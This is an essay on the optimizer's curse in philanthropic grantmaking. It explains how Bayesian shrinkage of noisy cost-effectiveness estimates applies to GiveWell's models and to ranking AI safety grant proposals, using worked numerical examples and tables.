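Suppose a gambler wants the coin most likely to land heads. He knows that one coin lands heads 90% of the time. There are also 1,024 fair coins, but he doesn't know they are fair, and thinks every frequency of heads from 0% to 100% is equally likely. He flips each of these 1,024 coins ten times. By Bayes' rule, a coin that lands heads all ten times has an expected frequency of 11/12, or 92%, so he prefers it to the one he knows. The chance that at least one fair coin does this is 63%, or 95% if there are 3,000 fair coins. So even though he follows Smith and Winkler's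 advice exactly, he will usually choose a fair coin over the one that lands heads 90% of the time.

One defender objected that the example gives the critic information the gambler lacks. That is true, and no method can protect someone from every false belief. But the gambler's mistake does more damage as the number of coins grows, so the correction has not removed the curse for him. He could discover the mistake from his own flips, since results from fair coins cluster around five heads in ten. A funder with one noisy estimate per grant and no reliable measure of the noise has no comparable check.

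Another reply is that everyone has a prior, whether or not they state it, so refusing to adjust estimates is not neutral. If noise is measured in orders of magnitude, a funder who takes every estimate at face value acts as if all orders of magnitude were equally common, so that a grant worth a million times the bar is as likely as one worth the bar. Few people would defend that belief once they saw it written down.

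The reply is weaker against someone like Christian Smith, who does adjust, using judgment. We can infer something about his prior from his decisions, but they may not determine it. Suppose a funder's estimates have noise of 1 order of magnitude, and the funder approves speculative grants only when their estimates exceed about 300 times the bar. That policy fits a prior with a median of 0.12 times the bar and a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, but it fits equally well a prior with a median of 0.0002 times the bar and a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude. If the funder's decisions are inconsistent, no prior fits them.

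Defenders also say that someone torn between several priors can average them. Suppose a grant is estimated at 10 times the bar, with noise of 1.1 orders of magnitude. The funder is considering two priors, with medians of 1 and 0.1 times the bar, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. A funder who gives the priors equal weight gets a posterior mean of 2.0 times the bar and should make the grant. One who puts 90% of the weight on the more skeptical prior gets 0.9 and should decline it. Averaging gives a definite answer, but the funder must then defend the weights instead of a single prior.

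The defenders have a stronger argument when they point out that overcorrecting is also an error. A funder that discounts unreliable estimates too heavily will favor safe, modest projects. titotal's simulation of 15 grounded and 15 speculative charities illustrates the loss. In one case, the funder assumes that both kinds have true values with a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars, but the correct figure for the speculative ones is 400. It gives speculative estimates a weight of 0.2 when it should use 0.8. It then picks a grounded option half the time and saves an average of 457 lives per million dollars instead of 622. If it makes the opposite mistake, assuming 400 when the correct figure is 100, it saves 89 instead of 157. The skeptical mistake loses more lives, though a smaller share of what was achievable.

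## What do funders do about the overstatement in practice?

GiveWell publishes its models, so outsiders can see where it adjusts a raw estimate. It combines the size of a health problem, a program's cost and the share of the problem the program removes, and states the result as a multiple of the good done by giving cash to poor households. Its best-known correction is for deworming, where most of the estimated value depends on one experiment in Kenya. Researchers surveyed the participants about 10, 15 and 20 years after they received deworming pills as children, and found incomes roughly 11% higher.

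### The deworming multiplier

GiveWell multiplies the 11% by 0.13, which it calls a replicability adjustment. SoGive's *Mass Deworming Replicability Adjustment* (2022) describes the adjusted figure as an estimate of what 100 perfect trials in the same place would find if pooled.

As Cohen, in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, explains, GiveWell would have expected an effect of about 1% without the Kenyan result, judging by the health improvements that deworming brings. The experiment found 10.9%, and GiveWell's best guess moved to 1.4%. In the shrinkage formula:

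w = (1.4 − 1) ÷ (10.9 − 1) = 0.04

This implies that the noise is nearly five times as large as the spread of the prior. GiveWell reaches the multiplier informally, from a study of possible mechanisms, a chain of subjective probabilities and an overall judgment, rather than calculating it from those two numbers.

The 0.13 looks like a flat discount, but Cohen's later work shows that it isn't one. The Happier Lives Institute had criticized GiveWell for assuming that the income gain stays constant for 40 years, although the measured gain fell from one survey to the next. Cohen therefore corrected each survey separately, starting from the same prior of 1%:

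| Years after treatment | Measured effect on log income | Multiplier | Corrected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.234 | 7% | 0.016 |
| 15 | 0.185 | 8% | 0.015 |
| 20 | 0.066 | 19% | 0.013 |

Bayesian shrinkage requires a smaller multiplier for a more surprising result, so applying the same 0.13 to a new trial would be a mistake. If the trial found a 5% effect, the fixed multiplier would give 0.65%, less than GiveWell expected before it saw any trial. Shrinkage with the same w would give 1.2%.

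Cohen gave equal weight to the views that the gain fades and that the surveys are three noisy measurements of one constant gain. This lowered the value of deworming by about 10%. GiveWell had earlier guessed a reduction of 10–30%, and said that if it had made the change in 2019, it would have recommended $2–8 million less for deworming, out of $55 million. Sempere (2022), in *Use distributions to more parsimoniously estimate impact*, suggests that an explicit allowance for the optimizer's curse might have made this error less severe. It could have done so only if GiveWell had allowed for more noise than the trial's statistics showed, because the mistake was an assumption in the model, which shrinking the trial result alone would not have exposed.

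### Correcting the inputs instead of the answer

GiveWell discounts other programs in the same way, by an amount that depends on the evidence. In the 2023 post that sets out its policy, GiveWell researcher Salisbury lists a 74% multiplier for vitamin A, whose trials are mostly old, and almost no discount for seasonal malaria medicine, which strong trials support. GiveWell also compares charities' reported costs with other sources. Many of its disease figures come from Bayesian models that have already pulled noisy local data toward regional patterns.

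Salisbury argues that these steps mostly deal with the optimizer's curse. His argument holds if a funder puts the posterior mean of every input into its model and the remaining uncertainties in those inputs are independent of one another. The mean of the inputs' product then equals the product of their means, so the model gives the posterior mean of the grant's value. Smith and Winkler's second proposition implies that the funder can rank grants by that figure without penalizing the uncertain ones further.

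titotal suspects that GiveWell's method still favors uncertain programs, since GiveWell treats two estimates alike even if one is much shakier after equal scrutiny. If the inputs really are posterior means, that is the right way to treat them. The objection succeeds where GiveWell has left an input uncorrected, and Salisbury reports two such cases.

GiveWell reduced its estimates of the effect of bed nets to account for mosquitoes that have become resistant to the insecticide. It averaged the test results for each country, although results within many countries ranged from 0% to 100%. The reduction was 59% in Chad and 14% in neighboring Nigeria. This adjustment alone made nets look twice as effective in Nigeria as in Chad, so a funder choosing between countries would have chosen partly on noise. A Bayesian model that other researchers had published gave much smoother results across borders.

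In the other case, GiveWell divided estimated rotavirus deaths by estimated diarrhea deaths in each region. The result implied that a rotavirus vaccine could address only 2% of child diarrhea deaths in the Indian state of Bihar, compared with 36% in Bauchi, Nigeria. In a trial in India, the vaccine had cut severe stomach illness by 54%. Salisbury concludes that slicing data by age, region and disease makes a funder especially likely to select on noise. GiveWell had not yet audited every input when he wrote.

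Salisbury gives several reasons against using raw data as inputs and shrinking only the final figure. Researchers have better intuitions about how much deworming could plausibly raise incomes than about how cost-effective a deworming program could plausibly be. If the inputs were raw, researchers could no longer state their best guess about any single one, and mistakes would be harder to spot. Some inputs, such as how many years of delay a campaign saves, come from judgment, so there is no raw data to use.

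These are good reasons, but correcting only the inputs ignores what the funder knows about overall cost-effectiveness, such as how rarely a program turns out to be 20 times as cost-effective as cash. GiveWell uses some of this knowledge informally. If its model rates one program at 20 times cash and another at 10, and staff don't believe the difference, Salisbury recommends finding the inputs that caused it and reconsidering them. This is also a form of shrinkage, but its strength is unknown and it happens only when a result surprises someone.

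GiveWell also limits overstatement by reserving its top-charity recommendations for programs with many randomized trials behind them, which excludes the noisiest estimates. This rule gives up little value if speculative programs have the same spread of true values as proven ones, but a great deal if their spread is much wider, as the variations on titotal's simulation showed. GiveWell does not apply the rule to all its money. From January 2023 to June 2024 it granted $295 million to top charities and $143 million to other organizations, according to the question *Does GiveWell still plan to model the uncertainty of their…*.

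### The prize-winning criticism

Noah Haber shared first place in GiveWell's 2022 contest for criticism of its work, winning $20,000 for arguing that it ignored uncertainty. His summary of the essay, *GiveWell's uncertainty problem*, describes GiveWell's rule as biased toward weaker and more uncertain programs. He proposed giving every important input a range, simulating thousands of combinations, and judging each program by a low point in the results, such as the 20th percentile, which the program's true value would have an 80% chance of exceeding.

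Haber's rule penalizes noise, but the size of the penalty doesn't depend on the prior. For a normal distribution, the 20th percentile is 0.84 standard deviations below the center. In titotal's simulation, the highest speculative estimate averages 388 lives per million dollars with noise of 200, so its 20th percentile is 220. The highest grounded estimate averages 194 with noise of 50, so its 20th percentile is 152. The rule would still usually choose the speculative option, which is actually worth about half as much as the grounded one.

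If the estimates already include a correction, the same rule penalizes uncertainty too much. The two grants in the earlier example with posterior means of 4.4 and 4.3 times the funding bar are almost equally good for a funder that wants the most good in expectation, but the 20th percentiles of their posteriors are 1.6 and 1.1. This excess penalty is Salisbury's main objection to Haber, because GiveWell has already marked deworming down for its weak evidence.

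A commenter on Haber's summary raised a different problem. Haber's demonstration drew true values from a normal distribution, which bunches programs together, so modest estimation errors easily change their order. With heavy tails, the best programs are too far ahead for modest errors to displace them. Haber replied that his rules are insensitive to how heavy the upper tail is. That protects a funder from fictitious successes, but it also means that real ones get no extra weight.

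Tanae Rao, who had entered the same contest with two colleagues, tried a full Bayesian correction. In *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, Rao shrank rough estimates for GiveWell's top charities toward a common prior. New Incentives, the vaccination charity, fell from second place to fourth. It came third when Rao assumed a quarter of the noise, and with an eighth the order did not change. Rao calls the approach rough and has since stopped endorsing all of the post's arguments. GiveWell later reviewed a New Incentives grant and found that it had beaten its forecast. One grant can't show that Rao's prior was wrong, but shrinkage does lower some estimates that were already too low.

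When GiveWell announced the contest results, it said that Haber's entry might change how it accounts for uncertainty generally. So far, the change has been in what it reports. Salisbury promised ranges around important inputs and final figures, and gave a simplified example for bed nets in Uganda, with a best guess of 18 times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers and a 25th to 75th percentile range of 7 to 27 times. If the distribution is lognormal, its standard deviation is about 0.43 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 2.7, even though bed nets are one of the best-studied programs in philanthropy.

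Sometime after mid-2024, an anonymous questioner asked whether GiveWell still meant to publish such ranges. Alex Cohen answered that GiveWell had not yet added them for its final figures but should. He said it still did not plan to base decisions on them, and preferred to guard against the optimizer's curse with its skeptical inputs.

### Bets on hits, and separate budgets

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds work that is much more speculative than GiveWell's top charities, including most of the AI safety grants that Hazell described. In 2016, Karnofsky set out an approach for it that he called hits-based giving. Like a venture capitalist, the funder accepts that most grants will fail, since a few large successes can make up for the failures. It does not require strong evidence or expert agreement in advance. His examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for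 the Green Revolution.

In Bayesian terms, hits-based giving is a bet that true values have a heavier tail than the errors, so high estimates need only a light correction. It has no step for correcting the estimates, and it makes overstatement harder to notice because the funder expects most grants to fail. The famous successes don't show how common such grants are, and neither does MATS.

Coefficient Giving's other main practice, worldview diversification, does limit the damage from the optimizer's curse. A worldview is a set of beliefs and values, such as whether to give weight to animals or to people who don't yet exist. The funder sets aside a substantial budget for each worldview it finds plausible, rather than comparing all grants on one scale and giving everything to the highest-scoring ones. Alex Berger, its head, commented on titotal's charity simulation that the curse is "an issue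 for us at Coefficient Giving too" and one of many reasons he still finds worldview diversification attractive.

In that simulation, a funder that gave half its money to the top grounded option and half to the top speculative one would save about 117 lives per million dollars. Following the highest estimate would save 89, and using a correct Bayesian adjustment would save 157. If speculative options varied four times as much in true value, the split would save 388 and the correct adjustment 622. Splitting the budget is therefore a hedge for a funder that doesn't know the right prior, but a funder that knows it would do better with shrinkage. Splitting also doesn't reduce the overstatement within each budget. It only keeps errors about AI safety grants from drawing money away from global health.

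### Several perspectives at once

In 2014 Karnofsky gave a more general defense, distinguishing two ways of reaching a decision. In sequence thinking, a person breaks a question into steps, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever follows. The program officer's model of the $500,000 grant is an example. In cluster thinking, a person looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as an explicit model, expert opinion and how similar projects have gone, and weighs their conclusions. A shaky perspective gets little weight even if its claim is extreme, so a doubtful argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another counts for no more than a doubtful argument that it is 10 times as promising.

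Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, turned part of this into mathematics. Each perspective i gives an expected value eᵢ with an uncertainty uᵢ, which is the standard deviation of how far eᵢ might move if someone improved the model. If the distributions are normal and the errors uncorrelated, combining them in the standard way gives:

combined value = Σ(eᵢ ÷ uᵢ²) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ uᵢ²)

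When there are two perspectives and one is the prior, this is the shrinkage formula. Karnofsky applied the idea to a claim that a donation will save 10⁵⁰ lives. Someone might give the claim a one-in-a-million chance of being true and calculate 10⁴⁴ expected lives saved, but be so uncertain about that estimate that its distribution is almost flat over an enormous range. Combining the estimate with ordinary expectations about donations barely changes those expectations.

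A critic in the discussion under titotal's post objected that combining models and then maximizing expected value does not limit the influence of extreme models. That depends on how the funder combines them. Suppose it gives 99% weight to a model in which a grant is worth 1 times the bar, and 1% to a model in which it is worth a million times the bar. Averaging the two values gives about 10,000 times the bar, almost all of it from the unlikely model. Averaging their logarithms with the same weights and converting back gives 1.15 times the bar.

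The plain average is right if the models are rival descriptions of the world, one of which is true, because a 1% chance of a million is worth 10,000. Karnofsky's formula is for noisy measurements of the same quantity, where an extreme, unreliable measurement should count for little. A long chain of guesses about AI risk has features of both, because the funder's inputs are noisy and it may also be unsure which of two stories about AI is true. Karnofsky added a note that his worked example uses medians because its very heavy tails make the means unrealistically high. He expected the same qualitative result for means but had not shown it, and a funder that maximizes expected value needs the means.

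The critic also objected to Karnofsky's use of successful forecasters who combine many models as evidence. Their success shows that combining predictions improves accuracy, which is different from letting each perspective vote on what to do.

GiveWell's approach is closer to voting, with its estimates as one input among several. It also asks whether trusted experts are excited by a program, whether it trusts the managers and whether the grantee has a good record, and it does not always convert the answers into the same units. Salisbury reports that none of the people in finance and philanthropy whom GiveWell consulted would base a decision on a model alone. Using several inputs protects a funder from a single extreme estimate, but it doesn't remove the bias from selection, which, as Coverage Critic points out, affects informal comparisons too.

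### How AI safety funders score proposals

AI safety funders mostly use judgments of this kind, and how they combine them affects the overstatement. The Long-Term Future Fund has had several managers score applications from −5 to 5 and funded those whose average passed a set level. Averaging reduces errors that differ between managers. Because the scale stops at 5, a manager who thinks a project is a thousand times better than the bar can't score it much higher than one who thinks it is ten times better. This limits the effect of blunders but discards information if some projects really are that good.

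The Survival and Flourishing Fund has used the S-process, in which several recommenders each estimate how much good successive amounts of money would do at each applicant. They discuss and revise their estimates, and then an algorithm allocates the funds. The algorithm favors applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over applicants that everyone mildly likes. Suppose six recommenders value one proposal with independent errors of 0.4 orders of magnitude, about the spread that remained among Sempere's six researchers after discussion. The average of the six estimates would have an error of 0.16 orders, but the highest would be too high by 0.5 orders on average, or a factor of 3.

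Backing the most enthusiastic recommender can still make sense, since one person may know something about an applicant that a committee's average would obscure. But the funder should discount that person's figure more heavily than it would discount an average. Regranting programs, which give individuals a budget to grant as they choose, rely even more on the most favorable estimate, since an applicant needs to convince only one of them. None of these procedures, as the funders describe them, moves uncertain scores toward a prior.

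### Looking again, and paying in stages

A funder that can't measure the noise in its estimates can try to reduce it. When Coverage Critic published Christian Smith's criticism in 2019, GiveWell replied that it had looked for a way to adjust its models and found nothing promising, so it would keep questioning its research. For deworming, it had asked David Roodman, an adviser, to reassess the evidence independently, and had paid for studies that could have proved it wrong.

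Such scrutiny works best when the reviewer starts from the evidence and doesn't see the original estimate. Hazell's account of presenting proposals to busy senior colleagues suggests this is hard to arrange. A colleague who reads only the investigator's summary will repeat most of the investigator's errors. Rechecking only the leading candidates also misses good grants that scored poorly.

After a review, the funder has to know what the new number means before correcting it further. Suppose a grant has an estimate of 10 times the bar and noise of 0.5 orders of magnitude, and a reviewer arrives at 4. With the prior from the earlier examples, there are three possibilities:

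| What the reviewer's 4 is | What the funder should do | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| A separate raw estimate, equally noisy | Average it with the 10 on the log scale, then shrink once | 4.3 |
| The reviewer's final belief, after discounting the 10 for being implausibly high | Use it as it stands | 4 |
| The same final belief, mistaken for a raw estimate | (Shrinking it is an error) | 2.8 |

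In the last row, the funder has counted the same doubt twice. For deworming, shrinking GiveWell's 1.4% again with the same weight of 0.04 would give 1.02%, and the Kenyan experiment would have almost no influence. SoGive saw a similar risk in GiveWell's own procedure. When staff multiply a series of subjective judgments, it is hard to keep the same evidence from affecting more than one of them. Partly for this reason, SoGive based its own adjustment on measured effects and their confidence intervals.

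In a staged grant, the funder pays for a small first phase and looks at the results before deciding about the rest. GiveWell's *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact* (2026) describes a survey that reduced its uncertainty about several inputs for one program, and GiveWell used the answers when it decided to renew the funding.

For the invented $500,000 grant, with a prior centered on the bar, the posterior mean is 2.2 times the bar, but there is a 41% chance that the true value is below the bar. If a $100,000 first phase revealed the true value, the funder could withhold the other $400,000 in those cases. This would add about as much good as spending $75,000 at the bar, a gain of 7%.

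A first phase of this project couldn't reveal that much. Like scoring forecasts, it might check the team's chance of success but not the officer's guess about the risk of catastrophe, which accounts for most of the noise. Removing the error in the chance of success would reduce the total error only from 1.1 to 1.0 orders of magnitude, and would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of pushing the corrected value below the bar. A first phase could still save money by showing that the test can't be built.

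Funding grants in stages also reintroduces selection. If a funder renews only the grants with good first-phase results, those results will, on average, overstate the value of the renewed grants. The funder can avoid this by combining the original estimate with the first-phase evidence and shrinking the combined estimate once toward the original prior.

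## How much would shrinkage change which AI safety projects are funded?

Nobody appears to have published a ranking of AI safety grants both before and after shrinkage. The closest thing is a set of calculations that Michael Dickens, a donor choosing between causes, made in 2016. They treat AI safety as one cause among several, but they show how much the answer depends on the prior and the noise.

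### Dickens's comparison of causes

In *On priors*, Dickens measured value relative to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. He set both GiveDirectly's value and the median of his prior at 1. His raw estimate for AI safety work was 10⁴⁰, which is so large because it counts people who might live in the far future. He set a noise level for each cause's estimate, shown below in orders of magnitude, and tried several priors.

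| | GiveDirectly (noise 0.1) | Against Malaria Foundation (0.3) | Farm animal campaigns (0.8) | AI safety (2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 1 | 11 | 20,000 | 10⁴⁰ |
| Lognormal prior, standard deviation 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 16 | 225 |
| Lognormal prior, standard deviation 1.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 419 | 10⁸ |
| Power law, a = 4 | 1.0 | 6.8 | 34 | 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Power law, a = 2.1 | 1.0 | 9.4 | 2,667 | 3 × 10³⁴ |

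AI safety comes first in every row. Under Dickens's preferred prior, a lognormal with a standard deviation of 0.5, its lead over animal campaigns falls from about 36 orders of magnitude to a factor of 14. He rejected the power law with a = 4 because it made a dollar for AI safety worth as much as $94 quadrillion for GiveDirectly. He admitted that this was not a strong argument, since he was judging the prior by whether its conclusions seemed believable.

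The lognormal rows contain posterior medians, although Dickens calls them expected values. In the row he preferred, the posterior means would be 6.9 for the malaria charity, 26 for animal campaigns and 421 for AI safety, which is the same order as the medians.

The ranking depends on how much noise the estimates are assumed to contain. Dickens originally set the noise at 4 orders of magnitude for AI safety and 1 for animal campaigns. He then decided he had counted the same doubt twice, because the prior already allows for estimates that are too high. With the original figures and his preferred prior, AI safety would have a corrected mean of 7.9, and animal campaigns would rank above it with 12.

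Shrinkage did reverse the order in a larger spreadsheet model that Dickens built soon afterwards. His raw estimate for AI safety research was about a hundred times his estimate for animal advocacy, but after shrinkage it was only half as high. To put AI safety ahead, he had to widen the prior's standard deviation to 3 orders of magnitude, which he considered far too wide. The model at first ranked persuading AI researchers to care about animals highest, but Dickens later found that an arithmetic error had inflated that option's raw estimate by several orders of magnitude.

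In the comments on *On priors*, Carl Shulman objected that a model with a fixed prior cannot learn from evidence that the prior is wrong. He suggested combining several candidate priors and letting the evidence change their weights. He also objected to Dickens's proposal to give neglected groups a higher prior median, such as 10 for farm animals and 1 for the global poor. He pointed out that this counts evidence of neglect in full, while the model heavily discounts all other evidence for a top-ranked option.

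### Recent estimates for AI safety projects

Since 2025, several people have tried to estimate the value of particular AI safety projects. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch ranked video channels by viewer-minutes per dollar, multiplied by factors for audience quality, how faithfully the videos convey their message, and how well the message fits the goal. This score includes no prior. If the scores are about equally noisy, shrinkage would narrow the gaps between channels without changing their order.

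Shrinkage also can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply to the ranking, approves of the three quality factors but argues that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. Replacing viewer-minutes could change the order of the channels even if every number in the original ranking were exact.

Whole organizations are harder to evaluate. *GiveWell for AI safety* reports about 20 hours of work on the question and predicts that 100 hours would lead to quite different conclusions. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gives its results in quality-adjusted research years. The analysis assumed a tenfold difference in ability, but a reader who looked for it in the published code found that all the ability settings were equal to one. Whatever the explanation, it is hard to say how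 noisy the result is when an outsider can't trace a factor of ten.

The largest current list of proposals is FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts*, which covers 18 projects. FutureSearch puts their fundraising goals at between $50,000 and $2.9 million. Each forecast gives the probability of an outcome chosen for that project, such as 250 signatures from lawmakers for one advocacy group, or two official documents that cite one research group's new findings. Ranking the projects by these probabilities would favor those with easy targets, and the forecasts don't include estimates of how much good each outcome would do.

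*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* comes closer to providing a common scale. Fifty people with experience in AI alignment or grantmaking valued various goods relative to one extra technical researcher graduating from a program like MATS. Their median answer implied that such a researcher was worth $125,000, but individual answers varied widely. The survey's writer rounded the figure to $100,000 and advised using the results as a very rough starting point at most.

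A commenter noted that $100,000 is four to five times what it costs MATS to add one person to a cohort, which makes MATS look cost-effective. Another replied that the last person admitted is usually weaker than the typical graduate, and that other institutions have already paid for much of that person's preparation. Both points lower the estimate for reasons unrelated to noise. The survey's anonymized answers are public, so someone could use the disagreement between respondents to estimate the noise. But respondents valued broad categories, such as a think tank or a journalist, while a funder has to choose between particular applicants.

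### Six proposals and money for three

An invented example can show what shrinkage would do if the missing figures were available. A funder has six proposals that cost the same and can afford three. Proposals A and B extend programs with a track record, while D, E and F are new lines of research whose value rests on long chains of guesses. The table gives the posterior means under two lognormal priors, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, and a power-law prior with a = 2. All three priors have a median of 0.32 times the funding bar, or half an order of magnitude below it. Values are in multiples of the bar.

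| Proposal | Estimate | Noise (orders of magnitude) | Lognormal, 0.5 | Lognormal, 1.5 | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| B | 3 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| C | 6 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| D | 40 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 57 | 5.2 |
| E | 15 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 29 | 2.8 |
| F | 100 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 108 | 6.5 |

A funder that goes by the raw estimates picks F, D and E. With the narrow lognormal prior it should pick A, B and C, so the correction replaces the entire list. With the wide prior it should still pick F, D and E. With the power law it should pick F, D and either A or C, which are almost tied.

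Under the wide prior, every corrected value is higher than the raw estimate, even though the posterior medians fall from 100 to 11 for F and from 40 to 9 for D. The corrected values are means, which include a small chance that the grant is extraordinary. F has about a 1 in 57 chance of being worth more than 1,000 times the bar, and that chance accounts for half of its mean.

With a lognormal prior, the posterior mean is higher than the estimate whenever the estimate is below the prior mean, no matter how noisy the estimate is. The prior mean here is 0.32 × 10^(1.15 × 1.5²), or 123 times the bar, and all six estimates are below it.

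A prior mean of 123 is hard to believe because it implies that a randomly chosen, unread proposal is worth more on average than any of the six. About 40% of that average comes from grants worth more than 100,000 times the bar. On the scale used earlier, a grant at that threshold would remove ten percentage points of existential risk for $1 million.

Widening a lognormal prior while holding its median fixed raises its mean, so the second prior is more optimistic than the first as well as less certain. A fairer comparison keeps the mean at 0.61, its value under the narrow prior, and lets the median fall to 0.0016. The corrected values are 14 for F, 11 for D, 5.6 for E, 4.8 for C, 3.7 for A and 2.8 for B. The funder would still choose F, D and E, as with the raw estimates, but E would now only narrowly beat C.

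### How wide would the prior have to be?

The list changes one proposal at a time as the prior widens. With the median fixed at 0.32, D replaces B when the standard deviation reaches about 0.6 orders of magnitude, F replaces A at 0.68, and E replaces C at 0.83. A funder that thinks true values typically vary by a factor of 4 should choose A, B and C, and one that thinks they vary by a factor of 7 should choose D, E and F. If the mean is fixed instead, the changes happen at standard deviations between about 0.7 and 1.3.

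There is very little evidence about the prior's real standard deviation. One commenter on the survey thought that researchers who all fit its description of an exceptional technical researcher could differ in impact by four or more orders of magnitude. If four orders cover the middle 95% of researchers, the standard deviation is 1 order of magnitude. Under that prior, the funder should choose D and F whether it fixes the median or the mean, with E or C third. But the commenter was guessing at researchers' actual impact, which varies more than the impact anyone could predict beforehand. The prior describes expected values, so its standard deviation should be smaller.

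Combining several priors, as Shulman suggests, saves the funder from choosing between two widths, but the funder still has to decide what the wide prior looks like. Suppose the funder gives 90% of the weight to the narrow prior and 10% to the wide one with the same median. Even after Bayes' rule adjusts the weights for each proposal, the wide prior largely determines the result, with F worth 20 times the bar, D 11 times and E 4.5 times, all ahead of A, B and C. If the wide prior instead has the same mean as the narrow one, it hardly affects the result, and A, B and C stay on top.

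The two possible mistakes lose different amounts of value. The next table gives the total value of three lists, in multiples of the bar, depending on which prior is right. The wide prior here is the one with the same mean as the narrow one.

| Proposals funded | If the narrow prior is right | If the wide prior is right |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 6.3 | 11 |
| D, E and F | 3.9 | 30 |
| A, D and F | 5.2 | 28 |

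A funder that doesn't know which prior is right has good reason to choose the mixed list, which achieves 81% of the possible total in one case and 94% in the other. These figures don't support always favoring the noisy proposals, because slightly different estimates would change them. They do suggest that funding the best few proposals of each kind loses little value compared with relying on the wrong prior.

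The formula can also give misleading results when its noise estimate comes from a program officer's uncertainty range. Suppose the officer's 80% range for C runs from 1.4 to 26, which corresponds to an estimate of 6 with noise of 0.5. She then learns that the project could succeed on a larger scale than she thought, and raises the top of the range to 260. This raises the center of the range to 19 but also raises the implied noise to 0.89, so with the narrow prior C's corrected value falls from 1.9 to 1.4, even though the news was good.

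Shulman found the same behavior in a later version of Dickens's model, where raising the optimistic end of one estimate reduced its corrected value several-fold. The formula treats the width of the range as measurement error, but the officer was using the range to describe how well the project might go. A funder should therefore ask its officers how wrong their estimates are likely to be, as distinct from how much the results could vary.

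### Errors that cancel within AI safety

As before, shrinkage does not change the list when the noise is equal. If all six proposals had noise of 1.0, a funder with the narrow prior would still choose F, D and E. The funder would only learn from the correction that the other three, with corrected values between 0.8 and 1.0, are not quite worth funding.

An error that all the estimates share, such as a wrong guess at how likely an AI catastrophe is, also leaves their ranking unchanged. For example, *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026) originally attributed a 0.75% probability of AI catastrophe to the forecasting group Samotsvety, a figure later corrected to 25%. The correction would multiply the estimated value of every AI safety project by about 33, which could change whether those projects look better than malaria nets.

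The funder has to keep such a shared error out of the noise figures it uses for ranking. Suppose the noise in the table covers only what is specific to each proposal, and the guess about catastrophe adds a shared error of 1 order of magnitude. The funder should correct the shared guess once for all six proposals, then shrink the rest of each estimate using that proposal's own noise. With the narrow prior, the list is still A, B and C.

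A funder that instead adds the shared error to the noise of every proposal would calculate corrected values of 0.99 for F, 0.98 for D and 0.90 for C, with A and B behind them. It would fund two of the three proposals it should have declined. It wrongly treats the estimates for A and B as nearly as unreliable as the others, although the shared error doesn't affect how the estimates for A and F compare.

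The shared error matters again when AI safety competes with other causes. Suppose the funder's estimate of the probability of catastrophe is ten times the center of its prior, with noise of 1 order of magnitude and a prior standard deviation of 0.5. Shrinkage multiplies the estimate by 0.27. A, B and C still rank highest, but their values fall from about 2 times the bar to between 0.5 and 0.7, so a funder that can support other causes should do so instead. titotal's simulated threats had twice as much noise in this factor. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, a forum post sharing Christian Smith's essay, worried that comparing such uncertain estimates with those for cash transfers could predictably lead donors to the wrong option.

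Few factors apply to every AI safety grant in the same way. Sempere's model of GovAI included a 30% chance that artificial general intelligence would be built in Britain. That probability matters for an institute advising the British government but hardly at all for research on how neural networks work. An error in it would change GovAI's place on the list.

Some factors affect many projects but not all. FutureSearch compared its 18 forecasts with one another and noticed that many depended on governments or AI companies formally crediting outside work, which they rarely do. It lowered 13 forecasts slightly, left four about the same and raised one, for a project that relies partly on the mainstream media. This correction mostly preserves the order among projects that need official recognition, but moves them down relative to projects that don't.

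The career advice charity 80,000 Hours faced a similar question about its videos. It guessed that an hour of watching is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 as much as an hour of reading its website. Even at 1/300, the cost per adjusted hour compared well with other programs it considers worthwhile, so the uncertainty didn't affect the decision to continue. The comparison takes the value of a reading hour for granted. Any error in that value would affect the videos and the website equally, but it would matter if 80,000 Hours were choosing between making videos and funding technical research.

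### The bar needs correcting too

A funder that corrects its estimates of proposals must also correct the bar it compares them with. Funders often set the bar at the estimated value of the weakest grant they recently made, since an extra dollar would fund something roughly as good. In the invented round, a funder using its raw estimates funds F, D and E, and E is the weakest at 15. Suppose it uses 15 as its bar in the next round, and then starts shrinking its estimates.

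A new proposal has an estimate of 10 and noise of 0.3. With the narrow prior, its corrected value is 4.8. If the funder applied a bar of 15 to corrected values, it would decline this proposal and nearly every later one. But the proposal's corrected value is four times that of E, the last grant the funder made, which was 1.2, and it is higher than that of any of the original six.

If all the estimates have the same noise and prior, a funder that corrects neither the proposals nor the bar will still approve and decline the right grants. The funder in the example goes wrong by correcting the proposals but not the bar. The money it wrongly holds back may do less good later if the important decisions about AI happen soon. The opposite error would be to shrink a bar that is already corrected, such as one based on GiveWell's figures.

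The bar and the prior also have to be consistent. If the average unread proposal were worth 123 times the bar, as the wide prior with the higher mean implies, the funder could beat its bar on average by funding proposals at random. A funder with that prior should conclude that either its bar is far too low or its prior is far too optimistic. If it often struggles to find grants above its bar, that is evidence against the optimistic prior.

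### Small grants as a way of learning

Shrinkage may penalize uncertain projects too much if it ignores what the funder learns by making a grant. A small grant to a speculative project can show whether it deserves much more money. Funders apply this idea to single projects by staging grants, and they also apply it across whole portfolios.

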